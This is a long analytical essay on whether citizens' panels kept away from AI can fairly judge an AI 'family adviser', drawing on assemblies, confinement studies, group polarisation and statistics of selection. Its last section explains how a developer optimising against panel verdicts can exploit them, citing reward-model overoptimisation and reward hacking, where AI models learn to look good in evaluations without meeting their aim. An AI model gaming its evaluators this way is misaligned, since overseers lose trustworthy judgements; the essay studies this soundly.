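France's convention on the end of life, which ran from December 2022 to April 2023, was larger than the Irish assembly on abortion and met for 27 days, compared with ten. Its 184 members met in nine three-day sessions. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council, a state advisory body, organised it. Members received an allowance modelled on jurors' pay.

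The French organisers recruited people by calling random telephone numbers, so recruiting by telephone is a legitimate method. The serious fault in the Irish case was that a recruiter chose people through personal connections.

About 76 per cent of the members who voted wanted France to allow assisted suicide, euthanasia or both, under certain conditions. The government introduced a bill in April 2024, but it lapsed two months later when the president dissolved the National Assembly. A new bill passed the National Assembly in May 2025 by 305 votes to 199. The Senate rejected it in January 2026, and the National Assembly passed it again in February, nearly three years after the convention ended.

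A delay before anyone acts on a panel's verdict is reasonable when citizens advise and elected politicians decide. It would be awkward for a panel judging the effects of an AI adviser, because the company might have replaced the adviser several times by then.

### Adding a control group

The Irish members voted only at the end, so the results don't show how much the hearings changed their minds. Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to measure this. Researchers survey a random sample of the public and invite some or all of them to a meeting, usually over a weekend. Participants read a briefing that people on different sides have checked for balance, discuss it in moderated small groups, and question competing experts. They then answer the original survey again. A control group answers the same questions without attending.

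In 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a poll called America in One Room and surveyed more than 800 others as a control group. Hewitt and colleagues later used polls of this kind as their benchmark for chatbots.

A control group helps because opinions may change during the project for reasons unrelated to the panel. Suppose 68 per cent of a panel approve of the new attitude to parents before it meets and 58 per cent afterward. Over the same month, a scandal about neglected pensioners lowers approval in the control group from 68 to 65 per cent. The panel's own effect is then a fall of about 7 points (10 minus 3). The first survey also lets researchers compare the people who came with those who declined, and so detect at least some of the self-selection.

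The 7 points would still combine the effects of the briefing, the discussion and the time away from AI. Organisers could isolate the effect of time away from AI by running a second panel that kept the adviser, as in the hotel example.

### Whether informed members still represent the public

Members who matched the public when they were selected may change their minds after 80 hours of evidence, and it is not obvious that they would still represent people who heard none of it. Laffoy suggested that members serve for no more than six months, partly because people who become familiar with the process may grow less like the public.

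Fishkin answers that a deliberative poll shows what the public would think under good conditions, with accurate information, opposing arguments and time to consider them, rather than what it thinks now. The participants represent everyone else because they started out like everyone else, and other people would presumably have changed in similar ways if they had attended. On this view, any difference between the panel and the public at the end is what the poll was designed to find.

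The argument depends on the conditions being good, and the organisers decide what counts as good. Two teams could take identical samples, brief them differently and reach different conclusions about what an informed public thinks. Discussion can also push like-minded people further in the direction they already leaned without making them better informed.

A further objection, from the philosopher Cristina Lafont, is that people who didn't take part have no good reason to defer to those who did. A voter who disagrees with an assembly can't tell whether taking part would have changed her mind or left her among the members who held out. In the example, 68 per cent of the country agrees with the adviser. If only 45 per cent of a panel chosen by lot ends up agreeing, Fishkin's argument gives the majority a reason to look at what the panel heard, but not to adopt the panel's view without looking.

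A quarantined panel would also start with the views of a public that the adviser had already influenced, so even under good conditions its judgments would not show what people would have thought without the adviser.

### AI as briefer, facilitator and note-taker

Assemblies are slow and expensive, and AI could make much of the work cheaper. Organisers can use it to write briefing papers, answer members' questions, guide discussions and summarise what people have said. Each use gives the AI some influence over what members read or how they express themselves.

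In *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions*, Anna Mowbray, then a student at the University of Bath, reports testing whether ChatGPT could write briefings for assembly members. She found its summaries of the ethical and legal questions about assisted dying clear and helpful. But the briefings contained no case studies or personal testimony, and the chatbot tended to agree with whatever view the prompt took and often cited sources that did not exist. Mowbray judged the output herself and did not try it on members, so the test doesn't show how they would have responded. Newer models may invent fewer sources. Members would find it harder to notice the tendency to agree with the prompt than a false reference, because they would see the briefing but not the prompt.

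Restricting a chatbot to approved material should reduce some of these risks. Researchers in Wuppertal built one for a medium-sized German town's assembly on how to encourage democratic participation. As Blank explains, they filled its database with information from the assembly's experts, and members could question it whenever they liked. She studied its effects through observation, interviews and surveys. Members decided how much to use it, so any difference between heavy and light users could reflect the kind of people they were. Even a restricted chatbot mentions some parts of an expert's evidence first and leaves others out.

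Members don't necessarily treat a chatbot's answers with suspicion. In *Questionable devices*, Waller, Moats and colleagues introduced ChatGPT into eight discussion groups in London, Cardiff, Edinburgh and Belfast on ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Each group agreed on a question for it early in the day and discussed its answer at the end. The researchers hoped the chatbot's oddities would lead people to question how the organisers had framed the issue. This sometimes happened, but too often participants simply used the chatbot as a source of information.

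Other researchers use AI to write on behalf of the group. *Supporting Citizens' Assemblies with AI Tools*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a test in a Finnish assembly on energy consumption, where AI could help draft questions for experts and summarise and edit the arguments in the final statement.

Tessler and colleagues describe a more ambitious system, the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each participant would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes. Participants then rank the leading statements and criticise the winner, which the system revises. A round takes about 15 minutes.

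In experiments, participants endorsed these statements more strongly than ones by human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. The system first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but gave minorities extra weight after processing the criticisms. This may be a reasonable way to find common ground, but it is also a moral choice about whose objections should count for more. On a panel, the weighting could determine whether the final statement says that children have "a duty" to their parents or only "a strong reason" to help. Members might approve either wording without realizing there had been a choice.

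### Who would join

Using AI could also affect who agrees to take part. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a February 2025 survey of 1,850 people in Germany about 12 tasks involved in running an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, three randomly attributed to a human and three to an AI. When a task was attributed to an AI, people were less willing to take part and expected the deliberation to be worse.

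The difference was larger among people who saw AI as risky, and smaller among those who thought it would benefit society or who tended to see it as humanlike. An assembly that advertised its use of AI might therefore lose some of the people most worried about AI, and quotas for age and education would not correct for their absence.

A panel that banned AI would avoid this problem but might have the opposite one, if people who rely on a chatbot every day didn't want to give it up for a month. The survey didn't ask about that, and it measured what people said they would do, not whether they turned up. Organisers could test for this by mentioning the ban in only half of their invitations, then comparing the views of the people who accepted in each group. They would still have to tell everyone about the ban before the real panel began.

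### Keeping people's own capacities

In a paper for the research institute DemocracyNext, Chwalisz and colleagues argue that the test for AI in assemblies should be whether members are more capable at the end than at the start, rather than speed. They compare the abilities that deliberation requires to muscles, which weaken without use, and list seven: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation.

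For each ability, they distinguish AI that supports people's own efforts from AI that replaces those efforts. A tool that turns a dense report into a podcast may help members reason about it, but one that weighs the competing arguments does the reasoning for them. Live translation lets people answer each other directly, whereas a chatbot that writes a member's contribution leaves her with less practice at explaining herself. They also warn against giving a transcript to an AI and presenting its summary to the group as "what you said". Practitioners told them this puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work.

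Chwalisz and colleagues hypothesize that stronger abilities are linked to better decisions. Experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which people did worse at fractions and reading after losing an AI assistant, give this some indirect support. But those experiments lasted minutes, and nobody knows whether an assembly that uses AI heavily leaves its members worse at deliberating a year later.

The paper doesn't recommend banning AI, and its distinction is not strict enough for a panel isolated from AI. A podcast made from a report might strengthen a member's reasoning and still influence her verdict, because the AI decides which findings to emphasise. The panel would have to give up even the tools that Chwalisz and colleagues approve of. Organisers would then need to pay human translators and people to read documents aloud, or the ban would in practice exclude members who need translation or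 find reading hard.

### Home between the weekends

The Irish assembly's work on abortion lasted 149 days from the first hearing to the last vote, and its members spent 139 of those days outside the assembly. Laffoy asked them not to comment publicly on the topic while they were considering it, but they could read the news and talk to anyone they liked.

Organisers often regard the time members spend at home between weekends as part of the process. Renwick (2017), in *The Citizens' Assembly on Brexit*, describes the three weeks between that assembly's two weekends as a chance for members to read the briefing papers and discuss the issues with family, friends and colleagues. Those conversations would break the isolation of a panel quarantined from AI.

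Organisers of citizens' assemblies have a good deal of experience in selecting and briefing panels, but almost none in isolating them. They could fit the ten days of Irish meetings into a single hotel stay so that members didn't go home in between, but members would then lose the weeks they had to think over what they had heard.

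## How long a closed group can keep judging

Most people could put up with ten days in a hotel. But a panel that waited several months for earlier AI influence to fade, or a permanent one that judged each new change, might stay closed for longer than the 265 days the Simpson jury was sequestered. Over that time, members might become unwell, stop thinking independently of one another, or lose touch with the society they are judging. These problems can develop at different speeds, so members could still be healthy and cheerful long after their verdicts had lost most of their value.

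### Six men in a simulated spacecraft

In the Mars-500 simulation, six men lived in sealed chambers in Moscow for 520 days, from June 2010 to November 2011, acting out a flight to Mars and back. They were 27 to 38 years old, had backgrounds like those of astronauts, and had trained together. The chambers totalled 550 cubic metres, about the same as a 220-square-metre flat. The men saw no daylight, had limited food and water, and spent their weeks on maintenance, exercise and experiments. Between days 54 and 470, their communications with mission control were delayed, as they would be on a real flight.

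Delaying messages to a panel would give its organisers time to find out who wrote each one before passing it on, though a delay alone doesn't filter any out.

*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) reports on the crew's sleep, mood and conflicts. Each man wore a wrist device that recorded his movements. Every week he answered questionnaires about depression and mood, reported any conflicts, and took short tests of reaction speed.

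On average the crew did well. They slept about 7.4 hours a day, showed no sign of depression as a group, and all stayed to the end. But the problems were spread very unevenly. One man reported some symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of the weeks, although only eight of his 74 weekly scores reached mild or moderate depression. Another had worsening insomnia, averaged 6.5 hours of sleep, and accounted for 64 per cent of the crew's lapses of attention on the reaction test. Together these two made 85 per cent of the reports of conflict. Two others stopped sleeping at the same times as the group, because one took daytime naps and the other lived on a day of about 25 hours. For a fifth of the mission, they were asleep while the others were awake, or the reverse. Only the remaining two showed neither distress nor changes in behaviour.

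A panel could report a good average mood even if one member was too tired to follow the evidence and two kept missing discussions.

The questionnaires may also have missed some distress. Before the mission, the man who later reported depression had scored lowest on a test of how much people exaggerate their good qualities (25 out of 100, against 56 to 81 for the others). Basner and colleagues therefore can't tell whether he was the only one who felt depressed or just the most candid about it.

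Of the 49 reports of conflict, 41 concerned mission control and eight concerned another crew member. A panel's organisers would be in mission control's position, and members who came to resent them might distrust an accurate briefing. Basner and colleagues suggest that giving crews more autonomy might help. Consistent with this, most of the crew in Mars-105, a 105-day pilot study in 2009, welcomed a final phase with less contact with the controllers (Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver, 2011, *Personal values and crew compatibility*).

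Most of the differences between the Mars-500 men appeared early and lasted, so a much shorter trial stay might identify people who would cope badly. Removing them would make a panel healthier but less representative, because it would leave out the views of people who sleep badly or get depressed on questions such as family duty.

Six volunteers are too few to show how often people would leave or become ill. If each man had a 39 per cent chance of leaving, all six would stay about one time in twenty. They were also healthy young men selected by space agencies, so a panel chosen by lot, with 70-year-olds and parents of small children, would probably find 520 days much harder. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* notes that psychological stress and sleep patterns did not change in Mars-105. Three months may therefore be bearable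 for similar volunteers, but these crews don't establish a safe limit for ordinary people.

### Values that change in isolation

Isolation might also change what members care about. Researchers have studied this with a questionnaire that describes 21 people, such as a man who likes to do things in his own original way. Respondents rate how much each person resembles them from 1 to 6, and their answers produce scores for ten broad values. These include benevolence, which is concern for the people one is close to, and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature.

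Sandal and colleagues used this questionnaire in Mars-105, and *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars* (Sandal and Bye, 2015) tracks the crew's values in Mars-500. *Personal value diversity in confinement and isolation* (Ma, Sandal and colleagues, 2019) covers a Chinese confinement experiment, and *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* (Sandal and Smith, 2026) covers male astronauts. *Individual Traits, Personal Values, and Conflict Resolution in an Isolated, Confined, Extreme Environment* (Corneliussen, Leon and colleagues, 2017) reports on Danish soldiers at polar stations in Greenland, who completed a longer version of the questionnaire.

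| Group | People | Time away | Values that fell | Values that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars-105 | 6 | 105 days | Achievement, benevolence, universalism | None significantly |
| Mars-500 | 6 | 520 days | Tradition, benevolence, stimulation | Self-direction |
| Chinese experiment | 4 | 180 days | Power, universalism | Benevolence |
| Space station | 12 | 168 to 215 days | Benevolence and security, which later recovered | Power and hedonism, which later fell back |
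| Greenland stations | 10 | Postings of 26 months | Universalism (just short of significance) | Power |

Over the 17 months of Mars-500, the men came to care less about tradition and the people close to them, and more about making up their own minds. The family adviser had pushed the public in roughly the same direction. A long quarantine might therefore give a panel on family duty the same change of view that its organisers wanted to remove. If the panel then favoured the new attitude, the confinement could be the reason.

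The evidence for such a drift is thin, though. Sandal's conference paper on the same crew, *"Groupthink" on a mission to MARS*, lists marked declines in achievement and tradition, so only tradition appears in both accounts. *Personal values and crew dynamics during long duration space missions* (Sandal, Smith and colleagues, 2019) reports that self-direction rose in both Mars simulations, but the earlier figures for Mars-105 show a non-significant fall. Researchers testing ten values would also find at least one significant change by chance in about two studies out of five, if the values varied independently.

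Some of the change might also have happened at home. In *Seasonal cycles in basic human values*, Bazaz, Hohm and Schaller (2026) found in answers from 31,981 Americans that the importance people give to benevolence, power, achievement and conformity varies with the time of year. Mars-105 ran from the end of March to the middle of July, so the season could account for some of the change. Sandal and Smith acknowledge that a matched group on Earth would have improved their study, and a panel would need a matched group too.

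When the astronauts answered again 7 to 10 days after the mission, their values had mostly returned to their earlier order, except that power ranked higher. The changes may have been a temporary way of coping. Organisers could ask panel members to confirm their verdict a week after going home, but by then the members might have talked to the adviser again.

People who volunteer for isolation may also be unusual before it starts. *Examining personal values in extreme environment contexts* covers 117 people, including 21 who spent the winter in Antarctica and 12 from Mars simulations. All the groups gave tradition a low priority, so a panel of similar volunteers would be a poor sample for judging what children owe their parents.

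### Groups that grow more alike

Members can stay well and still stop thinking independently. In Mars-105, the men came to see one another as more different, and formed three pairs that mostly cut across nationality. In Mars-500, Sandal found that the crew came to see one another as more alike in most values. They were also very reluctant to express negative feelings towards each other, and became more so near the end. Their values may not have converged, since people who hide their disagreements seem more alike than they are. But a panel whose members hide their disagreements has lost much of the benefit of having several judges.

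Experiments show that discussion can make opinions converge quickly. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 people in Colorado discuss same-sex civil unions, climate change and affirmative action in small groups. Some groups came from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and others from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Afterwards, on all three issues, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Members of each group also agreed with one another more than before.

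This is group polarisation, in which like-minded people end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. Both cities considered the same questions and moved in opposite directions, so where a group started seems to have mattered more than the merits of the arguments. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) also found, in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, that even people's anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike, so a secret ballot would not undo the effect.

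Sunstein (2009) argues that separation from outsiders makes polarisation worse, because members can discredit outsiders' views and nothing interrupts the process. A quarantine deliberately creates this separation. A panel chosen by lot would start with more varied views than the Colorado groups, but not always varied enough. If 68 per cent of members share the adviser's view and organisers seat them at random in sixes, about 38 per cent of tables will have at least five people who share it.

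Better discussion rules may help a closed group. In *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) surveyed people in Finland about immigration, selected those with permissive or restrictive attitudes, and randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups. The discussions followed the norms and procedures of organised deliberation. People with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even in like-minded groups, and participants learned about as much in like-minded groups as in mixed ones. Grönlund and colleagues conclude that deliberative norms can reduce the harm of talking only to people who agree.

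The study compared like-minded groups with mixed ones. It didn't compare groups that had rules with groups that had none, so its result doesn't show how much the rules contributed. The topics and countries also differ from those in the Colorado study. Tolerance might simply be easier to defend in a polite discussion about immigration.

Such an imbalance can move a group even if its members don't start out on one side. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) reports a study of more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total. After deliberating, juries systematically awarded more than their median member had favoured beforehand. The researchers attribute this to higher awards being easier to argue for than lower ones. On a panel, "nobody should have to give up her life for a parent" might be easier to say aloud than "she should have stayed". Organisers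 could ask a few members to prepare the less popular case at each session, and rotate the job so that nobody becomes the permanent dissenter.

Organisers probably can't solve the problem by choosing members less prone to polarise. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) found that, in a Finnish experiment on immigration, participants whose views became more extreme had similar social, cognitive and emotional profiles to those whose views became more moderate. Organisers also shouldn't ban like-minded meetings altogether. *Talking with like-minded people* (Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund) points out that such groups can make it easier to take part for people who find political disagreement difficult. Carers, for example, could meet alone for an hour before joining a mixed table.

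These experiments were far shorter than a year in a closed group, where personal quarrels can also affect opinions. At the Greenland stations, a dispute between two men who had to work together led others to take sides. If that happened on a panel, members might start voting with their friends.

The formula for correlated errors used earlier for juries shows how much reliability a panel could lose. Thirty members whose errors correlate at 0.05 are about as reliable as 12 independent people. If a year together raises the correlation to 0.3, they are only about as reliable as three, and even a panel of a thousand would be no more reliable than 3.3 independent people (one divided by 0.3).

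To check whether living together has made a panel's members think more alike, organisers could give them a question they have never discussed and collect sealed answers before anyone speaks. They would give the same question to a new group chosen in the same way. If the panel's answers are much closer together than the new group's, living together has probably had this effect, and organisers should consider ending the panel's term.

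### Losing touch with the outside

How quickly members' knowledge goes out of date depends on what they have to judge. After a year inside, a member would still know what it is like to have an ageing mother. She would be much less able to judge a new kind of AI companion that became popular after she went in, because she would never have seen a friend use one. Witnesses could describe it, but she couldn't compare their accounts with her own experience.

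Sending in news would help, but news can carry AI influence. It also has to come from someone. In Mars-105, the French and German crew members received clips from television news every day, while the Russians got written news three times a week. Six men in the same chambers therefore had different sources of information about the world. A panel would need a common supply, and its editor would influence the members for as long as they stayed. (In Taylor's 100-year box, that editor would be the AI.)

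Members might also lose interest in events outside. Corneliussen and colleagues suggest that the decline in universalism among the Greenland soldiers may reflect this. The soldiers at the larger station had email and could sometimes telephone home, so if the explanation is right, access to information may not be enough to keep members interested. But the decline was not quite statistically significant, and a questionnaire about values doesn't measure what people know.

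Before each new question, organisers could give the same factual test to the panel and a random sample of the public, then retest the panel after the briefing. If members still did much worse than the public, the question should go to a newer panel. The test wouldn't detect every gap, since members could learn how many people use AI companions without understanding why anyone wants one.

### One long panel or several short ones

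Short terms limit strain and drift, and bring in people who know what has changed outside the group. But every newcomer comes from a society where most people use the adviser, and brings the adviser's influence with her.

Suppose the adviser's effect on a person halves every 16 weeks after she stops using it, a rough figure from the policy experiments. Suppose also that a panel has 24 seats and sits for two years, and that nobody leaves early. If each term lasts T weeks and the half-life is h weeks, the average share of the effect that remains over a term is h / (T × ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h)).

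| Length of term | People needed over two years | Average share of the adviser's effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 192 | 76% |
| 6 months | 96 | 60% |
| 1 year | 48 | 40% |
| 2 years | 24 | 22% |

These figures probably overstate the benefit of long terms. The half-life is based on short conversations, and the effect of five years of advice may fade much more slowly. If it does, members would endure a long confinement for little benefit.

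Newcomers could also give up AI for 12 weeks before joining. With one-year terms, this would lower the average remaining effect from 40 to about 24 per cent. Doing this at home would spare them 12 more weeks of confinement but leave them open to ambient exposure from family, colleagues and the news.

Organisers also have to decide whether to replace everyone at once or a few at a time. The space station replaced three of its usual six crew members about every three months. The astronauts' concern for one another was lowest around the middle of their missions, when newcomers arrived and the command changed. Sandal and Smith think the crew may have been working out a new hierarchy, although people in isolation sometimes go through a low period around then anyway. A panel should at least avoid changing members halfway through a question.

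Replacing members gradually preserves the panel's experience, but newcomers may also adopt the existing members' habits and opinions. A completely new panel doesn't inherit these, and it could decide one of the old panel's questions again without knowing the earlier verdict. If the verdicts differed, the old panel might have drifted or the new one might have absorbed more recent AI influence, so organisers would have to investigate before trusting either verdict.

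For most questions, a series of short panels looks better than one long-serving panel. Short terms are better for members' health and independence, and help keep their knowledge up to date. The only advantage of long terms is that they give AI influence more time to fade, and members can do some of that waiting at home.

### Consent and the right to leave

The Mars-500 crew gave written consent, received payment and could leave at any time. In an earlier simulation at the same Moscow institute, Basner and colleagues report, one crew member left on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's celebration. The crew members in that simulation hadn't known each other or trained together beforehand, so panel members might benefit from spending a few days together before they commit.

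A panel should give its members the same right to leave, because consent on the first day can't cover everything that happens later. A woman may agree to six months away and then learn in the second month that her father is ill. Someone independent of the organisers could ask each member privately every few weeks whether she wants to go on. Organisers should also pay by the day, since a large payment at the end would pressure people who need the money into staying against their will.

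But departures can change a panel's verdict even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 68 members of a panel of 100 approve of the new attitude to parents. Many of these supporters miss the adviser, and 40 per cent of all supporters leave, compared with 10 per cent of opponents. About 41 supporters and 29 opponents remain, so approval falls from 68 to 59 per cent. Quotas for age or sex might not reveal the problem, because the people who left could be similar in age and sex to those who stayed.

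Departures might also make a group more extreme. A member who disagrees with the others at dinner every night has more reason to leave than those who agree, and once she leaves, the others will hear fewer objections.

Organisers could keep reserve members in isolation from the start, so that replacements would have heard the same evidence and spent as long away from AI. This would be expensive, and the reserves would be confined like full members but be less likely to vote. Like full members, they should be able to leave.

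An easier precaution is to collect a sealed provisional view from each member at regular intervals and publish the final result both with and without the people who left. In the example, counting the leavers' last recorded views would bring approval back to 68 per cent. Some leavers would have recorded those views before hearing all the evidence, so the higher figure would not simply replace the lower one. But if the two figures fell on opposite sides of the majority needed for a verdict, the organisers should treat the question as undecided.

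## What an AI can learn from a panel's verdicts

Even a perfectly isolated panel has to report its verdicts for anyone to use them. If the company that runs the family adviser uses them to decide how the adviser should handle questions about ageing parents, the adviser will come to suit that panel, although no panel member has ever spoken to it.

Simple selection is enough to cause this. The company drafts a few dozen policies for the adviser, and human staff summarise each one on a page so that panel members don't read AI text. The company adopts the policy with the highest rating, drafts variations on it and sends those to the panel. By chance, the panel includes many people who have nursed a parent, and they favour policies that let the carer decide. After ten rounds, the adviser may side with the carer in nearly every family dispute, including those where the carer is wrong.

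According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target. The panel's rating may be a good guide to the first policies the panel sees, because nobody chose them for their appeal to its members, but it is a poorer guide to a policy that has won ten rounds.

### The best of 1,000 proposals

Part of the problem is luck. Suppose the company submits 1,000 equally good policies. A fixed panel of 100 members rates them all, and individual ratings vary around a policy's true merit with a standard deviation of 1. As with the earlier random panel of 100, the average for each policy will typically be off by about 0.1. Some averages will be too low and others too high, and the company will pick the highest.

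*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, a paper on extreme values, gives a formula for the largest of n random draws from a bell curve, measured in standard deviations:

(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For 1,000 draws this comes to about 3.24, so the winning policy will score about 0.32 above its true merit on average. Anyone who forgot that the company had picked the winner from 1,000 would take a lead of more than three standard errors as strong evidence. The same formula gives the overstatement for other numbers of policies and members:

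| Equally good policies | Panel of 100 | Panel of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The calculation assumes that members err independently and that the panel's error on one policy is unrelated to its error on the next. If members' errors on each policy correlate at 0.05, the panel's average is typically off by 0.24 and the winner scores about 0.79 too high.

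Similar policies have the opposite effect, because 1,000 variations on one draft amount to fewer than 1,000 separate attempts. Yang and Chen work this out in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) for developers who privately test several versions of a chatbot and publish the best. Their example uses 27 versions, the number Meta reportedly tried before one release. Those 27 might count as 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how alike the versions are.

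Selection of this kind already happens with human judges. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few companies test versions privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real site showed that a company could gain an advantage even by entering identical models.

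Luck alone doesn't make selection harmful. If the true merit of the 1,000 policies has a standard deviation of 0.2, the winner will score about 0.72 above the average policy but actually be about 0.58 better. The company will overestimate it but will still have chosen well.

### Preferences that training can exploit

A systematic preference, such as the one for carers, can do more damage. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which an AI chooses among three answers whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The AI gives each of the first two 49 per cent of the time and the third only 2 per cent of the time.

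A score that depends 60 per cent on acceptability and 40 per cent on something irrelevant ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks trustworthy in everyday testing. But the rare answer, which is the worst of the three, gets the highest score if it has enough of the irrelevant quality (on these numbers, over 0.75 more than the best answer has). Training the AI to score higher then makes that answer common.

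A company can also train a second AI model to predict the panel's verdicts, and then adjust the adviser to give answers the model predicts the panel would favor. Once the panel has answered, the company can use this model millions of times, so limiting the number of questions to the panel doesn't limit how much the company can adjust the adviser.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the best-known experiment on this. Human judgements cost too much to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large AI model played the part of the people, and smaller models learned to predict its preferences. The researchers then looked for answers that the smaller models rated highly, either by picking the best of many or by further training. As they pushed harder, the large model's rating of those answers rose at first and then fell. When they picked the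 best of many, its rating R followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the AI's behaviour has moved from where it started, α measures how much early changes help, and β measures how fast the benefit runs out. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. If random error were the only problem, quality would have kept rising, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any the smaller models had learned from.

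More comparisons gave better results, but the smaller models learned very little from fewer than about 2,000. A panel that spends a weekend on each question will never produce that many verdicts. It could if each of its 100 members judged 20 pairs of short cases, but they would give each pair much less thought. Collecting fresh judgements between rounds of training should also help, but by the researchers' analysis it doesn't reduce the part of the error that comes from selecting answers that scored well by luck.

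*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much a given amount of feedback can improve an AI. Using up to 300,000 comparisons, they found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises that gain by only about 40 per cent. A developer with little feedback should therefore change its AI only a little, because larger changes risk fitting the errors in the feedback.

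Aouad and colleagues also used a large model in place of people, so neither experiment captures the mistakes that human judges make. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, since people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in AI models, which learn to look good in an evaluation without meeting its aim. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, lists the question of when it is safe to optimise a learned score among the most important open problems in the field.

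### The reusable holdout

Statisticians have a similar problem when they test many ideas on the same data. An analyst usually builds a model using one part of the data and tests it on the rest, called the holdout set. The first test is reliable because she didn't use the holdout set to build the model. But if she changes the model after seeing its score, the new model depends partly on chance patterns in that set. After many such changes, a high score may show only that the model fits the holdout set.

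*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) used random data to show that reusing a holdout set can make a model look more accurate than it is. The records were labelled as if by coin toss, so no model could predict the labels more than half the time. A simulated analyst started with 10,000 variables and kept 500 that seemed related to the labels in both the training data and the holdout set. When tested on that same holdout set, the resulting model appeared to be right 63 per cent of the time.

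Their remedy is to let the analyst consult the holdout set only through a program that reveals very little about it. If a result from the main data is close to the result from the holdout set, the program only confirms the match. Otherwise it reports the holdout result with random noise added. The noise hides the contribution of any single record, which stops the analyst from fitting her model to chance features of the holdout set. The program can answer a huge number of questions if few of them fail the check. Hardt (2015), in a blog post also called *The reusable holdout*, explains that the number allowed to fail grows roughly with the square of the number of records.

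Short answers help even without noise. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves this by counting the different histories of answers an analyst might have seen. Suppose any bad policy written in advance has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a randomly chosen panel. Ten yes-or-no answers can come in 1,024 different sequences, and the company could write a different next policy for each. The proof multiplies 1,024 by 1 in 1,000, which is more than 1, so it guarantees nothing. If the rules allow at most one yes among the ten, only 11 sequences are possible, and the chance that a bad next policy gets through is at most 11 in 1,000.

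In practice, reusing test data has done less harm than theory suggests it could. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, shows entrants their scores on one set of data throughout a contest and picks the winner with another set that it uses only once. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the rankings from the two sets in more than 100 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* observes that statisticians wanted test sets locked away and practitioners did the opposite, yet benchmarks still worked in some sense. A company that submits a few policies a year may therefore learn little that it can exploit. But this evidence comes from data sets usually much larger than a panel, on tasks where people agree about the right answers.

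### How a panel differs from a data set

A panel of 100 is too small for the formal guarantees. Checking ten policies to within ten percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence and an allowance of one failed check, would take about a million people by the formula in the longer paper. Dwork and colleagues say they don't intend the settings in their proof for direct use. Looser settings worked in their experiment, but its holdout set had 10,000 records.

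The guarantees in that formula also depend on the records being independent, but panel members talk to each other. If one member persuades 30 others to vote as she does, her absence would change 31 votes, and noise designed to hide a single vote would not hide her influence.

Unlike consulting records, consulting a panel can change its later answers, because members remember earlier questions and may want to be consistent. Once they realise their ratings shape an AI that millions of people use, some may exaggerate to push it further in the direction they like.

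Noise is also harder to justify in a moral verdict than in a scientific estimate. If 51 per cent of members approve of a policy, the families it affects would reasonably object if a random number turned that approval into a rejection.

Even if all these problems were solved, the method would protect only against an unrepresentative sample, not against a mistake the whole public shares.

### Limiting what the developer learns

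A fresh panel is the best protection against luck. If a second panel rated the winner of the 1,000 equally good policies, its average rating would be close to the policy's true merit, without the extra 0.32 that the winner gained by luck. The second panel must vote only once, as in Kaggle's final test, because a company that revises a rejected policy and tries again has started learning from that panel too. Using fresh panels weakens accountability, because no lasting body answers for the verdicts. When two panels disagree, the public may be unable to tell whether the evidence, the members or chance caused the difference.

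Asking the panel about 10 policies instead of 1,000 only halves the overstatement, and the company can use a model of the panel to choose those 10 from thousands of drafts. Organisers should make the company disclose how many drafts it tried and how it chose among them. Asking fewer questions also means that the company decides more matters itself, with no outside check.

If people outside the company choose the questions, the company can't avoid its adviser's weak points or submit a series of nearly identical cases to find out exactly what makes panel members change their minds. But whoever chooses the questions gains some of the power of those who control the briefing. The public needs to know who they are and why they left a question out, though the company shouldn't see the questions until it has finished the version under test.

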